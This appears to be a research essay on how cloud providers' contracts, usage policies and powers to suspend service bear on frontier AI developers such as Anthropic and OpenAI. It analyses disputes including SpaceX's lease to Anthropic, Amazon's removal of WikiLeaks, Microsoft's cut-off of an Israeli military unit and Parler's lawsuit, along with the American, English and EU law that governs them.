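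Anthropic then relaxed its rules further under pressure from large customers. Banks, law firms and healthcare companies objected that they could not let anyone store their confidential data, and even Microsoft, which sells Claude through Foundry, restricted its own employees' use of the models, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS (2026) described as built with Anthropic. Eligible customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for misuse and send any warning to the customer's staff (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention. On Bedrock that exemption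 runs until 31 December 2026.

Warning the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works badly when the customer is the wrongdoer. Limiting the scheme to eligible customers reduces that danger, and Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exemption if someone misuses it. But the case for relaxing the rule depends heavily on how well Anthropic and the cloud providers vet those customers, and Anthropic has conceded that verification is uneven.

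The retention rule also seems to have cost Anthropic business. The company's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes as slow for Anthropic. The newsletter lists the rule among the causes, along with disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, so how much the rule contributed is unknown. A developer can set one rule for every cloud platform, but the rule is hard to keep if the developer's biggest customers refuse to accept it.

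### Protecting the weights on someone else's machines

A developer that sells through a managed service also has to trust the provider with a copy of its model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and ignore its usage policy.

Bedrock keeps each developer's models in a separate account in each region. According to AWS's page on data protection, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. This protects customers, because developers can't read their prompts there, but it also means developers can't go in to check how well AWS guards the weights. AWS's service terms forbid customers to extract weights from its AI services, but those terms don't protect the weights from a careless or dishonest AWS employee.

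Developers address this risk in their safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards for dangerous models. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Cloud providers don't sign their customers' safety frameworks, so Anthropic could bind a host to this requirement only by writing it into their contract. The contract might require the host to use encryption, run background checks or allow Anthropic to inspect, but outsiders can't tell from the framework alone whether it does.

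### Where OpenAI's models may run

A developer and a provider can also agree on which clouds may offer a model. This affects usage rules because a downstream customer that dislikes one provider's rules can switch to another only if it sells the same model.

Until April 2026, Microsoft had this kind of exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. Under an October 2025 agreement, API products had to run on Azure, while "non-API products may be served on any cloud provider", as quoted by 3DTested. The exclusivity was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, and an independent panel of experts would verify any claim that it had. The companies announced no similar panel to decide what counted as an API product.

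On 27 February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that AWS would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents, and that the two companies would build a "stateful" runtime on Bedrock. Amazon also announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, on conditions that included exclusive hosting of this technology, according to Index.vn. On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that "stateless" API calls would stay on Azure, including those from a partnership with another company, and that Azure would continue to host OpenAI's own Frontier product, according to BTW Media.

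A stateless call carries everything the model needs, and the system keeps nothing afterwards. Even a chatbot can work this way, by resending the whole conversation with each question. A stateful system stores its progress, so an agent handling an insurance claim might read the file, ask a manager for approval, wait two days and carry on from the same point. OpenAI held that such a system isn't just an API, so it could run on AWS.

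The insurance agent still has to query a model at each step, and each query looks much like an API call. The companies dealt with this problem by splitting the product. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the runtime would sit on AWS, and Azure would host any stateless calls that came out of the Amazon deal. Amazon would then have been selling a service that partly depended on its rival's machines.

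In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action because it believed OpenAI couldn't offer Frontier through AWS without breaking its agreement with Microsoft. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Claims Journal, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An unnamed person at Microsoft said, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," according to TechSpot.

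Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that a new agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, and OpenAI published the same terms. The agreement made the companies' argument over stateful systems largely irrelevant, so they no longer needed a judge or arbitrator to settle it. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. By November, AWS's documentation listed rules for OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock.

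Microsoft kept one advantage, because OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so OpenAI might still have to wait if Microsoft could support a product but chose not to. The companies probably meant "cannot or chooses not to". It's unclear from the announcement who decides whether Microsoft "cannot", and a few months' delay on a new model could be worth a lot of money to either company.

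### Terms the companies keep private

A cloud provider and an AI developer also have a private contract, which may change how the published rules work. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman noted that these contracts often restrict use, but that it was unclear how far they altered developers' public policies. Klyman added that a customer in a restricted industry, such as a weapons manufacturer, might negotiate permission without the public finding out. Some negotiations do become public, as when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage limits. The US Federal Trade Commission has examined some partnership contracts for a study, but most outsiders must rely on announcements and standard terms.

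Those documents leave out the clauses that matter most when the two companies disagree. If Anthropic asks AWS to cut off a Bedrock customer, AWS might have to comply within an hour, or it might be free to investigate first and refuse. Anthropic might have a right to audit AWS's human reviewers, or it might have to accept their judgement. It is also unclear which company pays if AWS misreads Anthropic's policy and wrongly suspends a hospital's access.

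InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models. Anthropic was acting on a US government export control directive, which AWS had its own reasons to respect. AWS might respond differently if Anthropic asked it to drop a profitable customer over a disputed reading of Anthropic's usage policy.

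## Disputes in which a provider withdrew or threatened to withdraw service

Standard terms give cloud providers wide powers to cut customers off. Disputes show how providers use those powers, but few are public. Outsiders usually hear of one because somebody famous posted about it, a newspaper investigated or a politician issued a statement. If a provider suspended a little-known start-up for a week and then restored its service, probably nobody else would find out. The known cases therefore show what providers are able to do, but not how often they do it.

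No supplier of computing cut off a frontier AI developer in the cases below. The closest case is SpaceX's warning to Anthropic, which SpaceX had not acted on by late November 2026. Users would notice if a supplier shut down all of Claude or ChatGPT, but a supplier could suspend one research cluster without anyone outside the two companies knowing.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built it to train Grok. Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, now wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, much as it launches satellites for its competitors on fair terms. He added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

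No published contract text contains a condition about harm to humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported at the time that the condition was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. The two companies later described terms in their securities filings that include a notice period but no such condition. The clause may still exist in the unpublished agreements.

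Musk's wording is also far vaguer than a normal usage policy. If a criminal uses Claude to write malicious software, it's unclear whether Claude has "engaged in actions", or whether a few thousand victims amount to "humanity". Some readers might apply the wording only to a catastrophe, while others might apply it to a chatbot whose political views they consider dangerous, and Musk had previously accused Anthropic of hating Western civilisation.

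SpaceX was the only decision-maker Musk named. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would set the criteria himself and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Hajdari, in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, found no stated threshold for harm, which could leave the judgement to Musk alone.

Musk's knowledge of Anthropic's conduct seems to have come mainly from conversations. He wrote that before the deal he had spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he was impressed. In November he added that he knew some of them from his years at OpenAI. He did not describe any audits or any duty for Anthropic to report incidents. SpaceX might therefore learn about a harmful act by Claude from the news, and then have to decide whether the news was accurate.

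Musk gave a second reason for taking the computers back. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX had leased them to Anthropic for only 180 days, after which either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short lease. According to CNA, he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became "super tight". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that he wrote in early June that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end.

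These posts are not a reliable guide to the contract. Read literally, Musk's description on 28 May meant that Anthropic was guaranteed about nine months (180 days, then 90 days' notice). Under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus two weeks later, it was guaranteed only about six. Musk was probably counting the notice period as part of the 180 days. Since he was imprecise about the length of the lease, his post about harming humanity may not match a clause in the contract either.

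The second reason is also harder for Anthropic to dispute. Anthropic could answer an accusation of harm with evidence, for instance by showing that somebody else's model wrote the malicious software. It has no similar answer if SpaceX simply wants the chips for Grok. SpaceX could even cite harm as its reason when it actually wants the chips.

Ending the lease would probably cost SpaceX little while chips are scarce. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

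Musk repeated the warning on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. He said he would end the contracts if he felt Anthropic was doing "something really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. He had just remarked that the deals were fairly short and that either party could terminate them. This suggests he was relying on the ordinary right to give notice rather than a special clause about humanity.

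That right would have been slow to use. Under the October terms, the earliest exit dates are early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. Someone who sincerely believed that a tenant was endangering the world would be unlikely to want to wait more than four months. SpaceX may have an emergency power that neither company has described. If it doesn't, Musk would have to wait, or switch the machines off anyway and risk a claim for breach of contract.

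The companies have not described any procedure for Anthropic to ask someone else to review a decision by Musk. Anthropic's protection is mostly commercial. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. SpaceX also needs the revenue. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

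So far the relationship has grown. The agreements were still in force in late November, and Musk said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, several times what SpaceX then had. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* noted that neither company had announced such an order. In May, the investor Gene Munster put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80%. He attributed the remaining risk more to Musk's habit of changing his mind than to the wording of any provision.

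### Amazon and WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so it moved the site to servers rented from Amazon. Amazon removed the site on 1 December.

In a public statement, Amazon cited terms that required customers to own or control the rights to their content and barred content that would injure anyone. Amazon said WikiLeaks clearly did not control the rights to classified documents. It also thought WikiLeaks could not have edited some 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect the people they named.

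Amazon interpreted both terms itself, and both readings were open to challenge. US copyright law does not protect works of the federal government, so Amazon's first argument had to rest on some other kind of right. In its second argument, Amazon cited the size of the whole collection, but WikiLeaks had by then published only several hundred cables and was working with newspapers that removed some names. The fear of injury was still reasonable, and in September 2011 WikiLeaks published the entire collection with the names left in.

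The material was on a public website, so Amazon didn't need to inspect any private data. Shortly before the removal, the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had contacted Amazon to ask about WikiLeaks. Lieberman then announced the removal and urged other companies to follow. Amazon denied that a government inquiry or the attacks on the site had prompted its decision.

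The timing makes Amazon's denial hard to accept completely but doesn't disprove it. A company can sincerely apply its own rule to a customer it reviewed only because a senator's office called. Amazon would have less need to deny such pressure today, because its current agreement lets it drop a customer at a government's request.

Amazon can't have given much notice, because WikiLeaks spent only a few days on its servers. WikiLeaks moved the site back to a host in Sweden and did not sue Amazon, unlike the social network Parler and the Indian refiner Nayara Energy, which later sued their own providers. Within days, WikiLeaks' domain-name provider and PayPal had dropped it too, but copies of the site spread across the internet and the cables stayed available.

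WikiLeaks could move quickly because it was publishing text, which almost any server can host. An AI developer that lost tens of thousands of chips would find it much harder to move. In both cases, the provider was the first to judge whether its customer was harming people. No court reviewed Amazon's judgment, because WikiLeaks didn't sue.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to the report, the unit had collected calls from large numbers of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

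Microsoft (2025) responded nine days later that its standard terms prohibit this type of use. It opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, along with an independent consulting firm for technical help. Microsoft chose both advisers and kept the final decision, but lawyers examined the facts before it acted, which none of the three providers' standard suspension clauses requires.

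In May 2025, after an earlier review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft reported finding no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

The second review examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It did not open the unit's files either. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

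A provider can learn about a customer's use of its service without listening to the customer's recordings, because it has to measure what it sells. To bill for storage, Microsoft must know how much space a customer uses, in which region and under which subscription. Emails between its engineers and the customer may also show what the customer was trying to build.

Storage records alone don't show whether a customer is keeping a million phone calls or a large collection of drone video. The journalists had sources who described what was in the files, and Microsoft's records then supported parts of that description. Microsoft seems to have relied heavily on the press, since its May review had cleared the company and the August article led it to look again. A provider that promises not to read its customers' content will probably miss some serious violations until an outsider reports them.

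Microsoft told the defence ministry of its findings in the week before it announced its decision publicly, according to a document quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 25 September, Smith announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). This limited cut is consistent with Microsoft's 2019 standard agreement.

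In practice, the Guardian's first article gave the unit about seven weeks' warning. The newspaper reported that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

The slow investigation therefore gave the customer time to protect its data before the provider acted. Such a delay protects customers who are wrongly accused, but it has the drawback of helping guilty ones too. An AI developer accused of running a dangerous experiment would badly want those seven weeks to show that the accusation was false, or at least to copy its model weights elsewhere.

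Smith wrote in his memo that Microsoft had discussed the decision with the ministry, but he described no formal appeal. The unit's best recourse was to find another supplier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision. But the decision could not stop the surveillance if another provider was willing to host the data or had promised not to object.

### Project Nimbus

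Google and Amazon may have promised not to withdraw service from the Israeli government. In 2021 they won a contract worth about $1.2 billion, called Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to the government, including its military. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, that the contract forbids the companies to suspend or restrict the government's use of their services, even if that use breaks their standard terms.

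Under the reported terms, the government may use the services for almost anything Israeli law allows, with a few exceptions, such as infringing copyright or reselling the technology. If Google found evidence like Microsoft's, it could complain to the government but not disable the storage. A company that cut off service anyway could reportedly face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. The provider would therefore have to justify its decision, rather than the customer, as in Microsoft's case.

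According to the report, Israeli officials wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders or foreign courts to put pressure on the companies. Google has maintained that its terms of service and usage policy apply to Nimbus. Both accounts could be true if the policy formally applies but a separately negotiated clause stops Google from enforcing it by suspending service.

Neither company has published the contract, and their public answers have not settled the question. EFF wrote to both about how they were keeping their human rights commitments. It reported that neither replied substantively and that Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

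If the reports are right, a customer can negotiate terms that prevent a provider from cutting off its service. The size of the contract alone doesn't explain how Israel managed this. Its entire multi-year contract was worth about as much as Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX each month, yet Anthropic accepted a 90-day exit clause. Israel was a government choosing between bidders and had time to write its conditions into the tender, whereas Anthropic had more users than it could serve and needed chips within weeks.

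An AI developer might get similar protection from a provider that badly wanted its business. But a complete ban on suspension would stop the provider from acting when the developer's system was attacking other people's computers. The developer could more reasonably ask the provider to limit any suspension to the machines involved, give its reasons, and let an outside arbitrator review the decision within days.

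## Whether a court will review a provider's decision

An AI developer that loses its cloud service can ask a court to order the provider to restore it or to pay for the damage. Standard contracts exclude liability for most of the damage, so an order to restore service usually matters more. The developer can rely on contract law or on antitrust law, which limits what a company with market power may do to its rivals. Anthropic won rulings against the US government in 2026, as Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*, reported, but those rulings relied on rules that bind governments but not private providers.

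### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had run on AWS since June 2018. It removed posts after complaints instead of screening them beforehand. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter and Facebook banned President Trump and users rushed to Parler. Parler fell behind on about 26,000 posts that it admitted might have encouraged violence. On 9 January AWS said it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight on 10 January. Parler went offline that night and sued AWS the next morning.

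Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021).

Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach before terminating the contract. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke the usage policy, so its contract claim was unlikely to succeed. AWS said it had only suspended the account, but Rothstein found that this made no difference because the contract allowed either step in the same circumstances.

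AWS's 2026 agreement normally gives a suspended customer 30 days before termination, so a customer might gain something by proving that a "suspension" was really a termination. Even then, AWS could keep the service off for those 30 days.

Parler's antitrust claim relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Parler alleged that AWS had cut it off to help Twitter, where users posted similar material. It had no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and an AWS executive swore that they had never discussed Parler. AWS had signed a contract to host Twitter's main feed but had not started, so it had no Twitter feed to suspend. An AI developer whose provider also hosted a rival laboratory might be better able to compare how the two were treated, but it would still have to prove an agreement. Section 1 would not apply if the provider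 was favouring its own model, because that section requires an agreement between separate parties.

Parler also claimed that AWS had interfered with its business relationships. To win, Parler had to show that AWS acted for an improper purpose or by improper means. Using a contractual right in good faith doesn't meet either test, so this claim was weak for the same reason as the contract claim.

To get an injunction before trial, Parler had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer harm money could not repair, that fairness favoured an order, and that an order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states also accept a weaker case if it raises serious questions and the claimant would suffer far more than the other side. Parler said it faced "extinction", but it conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein made no finding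 on whether Parler would survive. She firmly rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host violent posts two weeks after the riot.

An AI developer accused of letting its model help criminals could face the same difficulty. A judge with only a few days to read the evidence may well prefer to leave a possibly dangerous system switched off.

### What happened to Parler afterwards

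At least six other large hosts turned Parler down, according to PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*. Parler came back online in mid-February with a smaller company, SkySilk. Finding a new host weakened its case, because a court has little reason to order a company to restore a service that the customer no longer needs. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* had predicted that, for this reason, Parler would lose its chance to appeal.

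Parler dropped the federal suit on 2 March and filed a new one in state court, this time for damages, as MyNorthwest reported. Amazon moved the case to federal court the next day, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services*. Months later, Rothstein sent it back to state court, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court*.

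Parler's *Complaint* (2021) in the second suit made better contract arguments than its complaint in the first. It argued that if AWS could terminate immediately for any breach, its promise of 30 days would never protect anyone, and courts try not to read a clause in a way that leaves it with no effect. Parler also challenged the requirement that it "ensure" users' posts complied, arguing that AWS had known for two years that Parler removed posts only after they appeared. Parler alleged that on 7 January AWS had called earlier problems resolved, and that Parler then deleted all 108 posts AWS flagged over the next two days.

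These are one side's allegations, but the point about "ensure" could help an AI developer, which can't stop every misuse either. A provider that knew this and took the developer's money for years would have trouble arguing that a single bad user amounts to a breach. The 30-day argument also had some outside support. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, one contributor thought it odd that AWS could avoid its own notice period so easily, though he considered the suit a long shot. Goldman thought the suit was doomed and blamed Parler for relying on a single host.

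Parler was an ordinary customer on standard terms, as are most customers in reported cases. A frontier AI developer's negotiated contract may lack the clause that made Parler lose. According to CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, providers also tend to assume that when a customer with a negotiated contract breaks a rule, it was an accident. It is reasonable to infer that a judge would enforce a negotiated suspension clause as literally as Parler's.

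### The American duty of good faith

Parler's second suit also accused AWS of bad faith. American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract. In Washington State, where AWS is based, the duty applies when a contract lets one side decide something that affects the other. In *Rekhter* (2014), the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that a state agency had breached this duty to home carers by cutting their paid hours.

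An AI developer would have to show that the provider's stated reason was not its real one. An email in which managers discussed holding back a rival's model would be strong evidence. But the developer would normally see such emails only when the two sides exchanged documents, long after it needed to regain access to the provider's computers. Parler had to seek its injunction before that exchange.

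The duty also can't override what the contract plainly allows. In *Badgett* (1991), the same court held that a bank did not act in bad faith by insisting on the terms of a loan. Wording that gives one side "sole discretion" makes a claim even harder to win. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company could market Tom Waits's recordings or, at its election, refrain. A California appeal court would not ask whether the company had refrained in good faith, because the contract expressly gave the company that choice and the company had paid for the rights.

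AWS's suspension clause gives a customer more grounds to challenge a suspension, because AWS's judgement has to be reasonable. But a developer that proved its suspension was unreasonable might get its service back and then immediately receive a lawful 30-day notice of termination.

### Contractual discretion in English law

English law has no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts, but its courts limit how a company uses a contractual power to make decisions. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP tanker, disappeared in the North Atlantic in May 2009, and BP concluded that he had probably killed himself. His contract let BP refuse a death benefit if, in its opinion, he had died by his own wilful act, and his widow sued.

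She won by three votes to two. The majority held that BP had reached its opinion badly, because it had not properly considered how unlikely suicide generally is and how strong the evidence for it should therefore be. The judges did not decide how Braganza died. A company with this kind of power must consider what is relevant, ignore what isn't, and avoid a conclusion that no reasonable company could reach. *Controlling contractual discretions* (Foxton, 2018) explains that it must also act honestly and not arbitrarily.

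Suppose a cloud provider's abuse team shuts down a model that is attacking the developer's own replica of a bank's network. If nobody at the provider asked who owned the target, an English court could find that the provider ignored the most important fact. If the team asked and had a sensible reason to disbelieve the answer, the court would probably leave the decision alone, even if the team was wrong. St John's Chambers' *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (2018) quotes Lord Sumption's explanation that a test of reasonableness concerns the outcome, while a test of rationality concerns how the person reached it.

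Courts apply these limits most readily where one side has much more power and its interests conflict with the other's, according to Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion*. A provider that sells a competing model fits that description well. But the limits apply only to a discretion, such as a power to judge whether conduct is harmful. A company need not act reasonably when it enforces an unqualified right, as Estates Gazette's *When are contractual terms subject to a Braganza duty?* notes. In *TAQA Bratani v RockRose* (2020), the High Court let partners in North Sea oil fields remove the operator without meeting the *Braganza* test, because their contract gave them an unqualified right to do so. Courts would probably treat a right to end a cloud contract on notice the same way. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* found that judges had been unenthusiastic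 about *Braganza* in commercial contract disputes.

### The English test for standard terms

A customer on standard terms can also challenge the clause itself. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier can't use its standard terms to exclude liability for a breach, or to provide much less than the customer reasonably expected, unless it proves that the term is reasonable. Courts consider the circumstances when the parties signed, including their bargaining strength and whether the customer could have got better terms elsewhere. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all exclude liability for lost revenue, so a start-up could argue that it had no real alternative. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with its own lawyers, would have a weaker case.

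The Act helped a small company, Timeload, keep its telephone line. Timeload ran an information service on a number containing 192, the number for British Telecom's own directory enquiries. British Telecom gave notice to end the contract under a clause that required no reason. In 1995 the Court of Appeal upheld an injunction keeping the line open until trial, because Timeload had an arguable case that British Telecom could not use the clause that way. The case resembles a cloud provider dropping a tenant that competes with it. But in 2003 a High Court judge held, in *Hadley Design v Westminster*, that the Act did not apply to an ordinary right to end a contract on notice.

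A developer can lose this protection by negotiating. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that the Act's rule on standard terms covers a contract only if the parties left those terms largely untouched. An AI developer that had won several changes to its contract might not qualify, even if the suspension clause stayed the same. The rule also doesn't apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, so a developer in California couldn't gain its protection just by writing English law into the agreement.

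### Refusing to serve a rival in American antitrust law

Under contract law, the developer has to identify a promise that the provider broke. Antitrust law can sometimes require a company to deal with a rival, whatever the contract says.

MCI wanted to compete with AT&T in selling long-distance telephone calls, but its calls could reach customers only through AT&T's local networks. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court said that a company in this position must prove that a monopolist controls an essential facility, that the company cannot practically duplicate it, that the monopolist denied the company its use, and that sharing it is feasible.

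Suppose a cloud provider with its own AI model ends a rival developer's contract. The developer can easily prove that it was denied access. It can probably prove that sharing is feasible, since the provider had served it for years, though the provider may say it now needs the chips itself.

The developer would have much more trouble proving a monopoly. Parler's complaint put AWS's share of the world cloud market at nearly a third, and American courts seldom find a monopoly below half. The developer could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters of chips large enough to train a frontier model. But Anthropic rents from several providers, which is evidence that no single one is essential. If a chip shortage left a developer unable to find another provider for six months, a court could find that the developer had no practical way to replace the facility, or it could treat the shortage as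 a temporary problem that new data centres will solve.

The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A law firm that bought its phone service from one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon gave the rival poor access to Verizon's network. The Court found no antitrust violation. It said that it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. It also warned that forced sharing may discourage companies from building facilities, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of access.

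The Court did leave in place an earlier decision, *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that smaller company even at full price. The Court inferred that the larger company was giving up profit to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko*, it described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of liability.

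An AI developer's case would be closer to *Aspen* than to *Trinko* in one respect, because the provider had chosen to sell it capacity and had profited. If the provider turned down a billion dollars a month and left the machines idle, a judge might well suspect its motive. But if the provider used those machines to run its own models, it would have an ordinary business reason for refusing the developer. The developer would also have to prove that the provider had a monopoly or a dangerous probability of gaining one.

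In a related case, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A California judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Because the users brought the suit, the ruling doesn't settle what OpenAI itself could have claimed.

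### The more open European rule

EU law bans a dominant company from abusing its position. For many years the leading case on refusing access was *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable to the company asking, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that company, and nothing justifies the refusal. The publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, so access was not indispensable. An AI developer that could rent computers from another provider would probably lose under the same test.

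In February 2025 the Court relaxed the rule for some digital platforms. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find charging stations. Enel wanted it to work with Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, but Google refused. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Google argued that access couldn't be indispensable, because drivers were using JuicePass more and more without Android Auto, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Android Auto* (2025).

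The Court held that this didn't decide the matter. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company may abuse its position by refusing another company's app access to a platform it built for others to use, if access would make the app more attractive and the refusal is capable of harming competition. Google could justify refusing if connecting the app would compromise the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what Enel needed within a reasonable time, and could charge for the work where appropriate.

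Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that *Bronner* concerned a network that its owner had built for itself, whereas Android Auto was always meant for others to use. Under that distinction, a court might apply the newer *Android Auto* rule to AWS, which Amazon built to rent out. SpaceX could argue for the stricter *Bronner* test because Colossus 1 began as a data centre for its owner's models.

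A developer that already had a contract might do better under an older case, *United Brands* (1978). A dominant banana supplier had stopped supplying a Danish distributor because it promoted a rival brand. The Court held that a dominant supplier may not stop serving a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice.

All of these rules require dominance, and a provider with a third of the market could dispute that it is dominant. The security justification would also help a provider that gave a dangerous experiment as the reason for its decision. *Android Auto* doesn't address scarcity, since one more app on a car's screen takes little away from the others, while a chip that serves one developer can't serve another at the same time. EU statutes impose separate duties that don't depend on these judgments.

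European review is slow, too. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, and the Court ruled seven years later, leaving the Italian courts to decide who won. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025) called the ruling "not a straight win" for the Italian authority.

### Arbitration and emergency orders

A developer that has lost access to its cloud computers needs a decision within days. A court ruled against Parler in ten days. The arbitration that AWS now requires of American customers may be just as fast, since the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules require it to appoint an emergency arbitrator within one business day of a valid request. But arbitrators' decisions seldom become public, so other developers learn little from them about how to interpret the same clause.

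Courts can also protect a customer while arbitration continues. *AB v CD* (2014) concerned an English-law contract under which one company marketed another's internet trading platform. The platform's owner tried to end the contract, which barred claims for lost profits and capped damages. The Court of Appeal held that these limits counted in favour of an injunction, because the marketing company might otherwise suffer losses it could not recover. An AI developer could likewise argue that a cloud provider's exclusion clauses favour restoring service. Parler weakened its own version of this argument by conceding that money would compensate for much of its harm.

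Companies that own computer systems can seek emergency orders too. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Comet, an AI agent that shopped on Amazon through users' accounts. The judge found that users' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet was using Amazon's website, not renting its cloud computers, so the ruling is only weak evidence of how a judge would treat a paying cloud customer with a contract.

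### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

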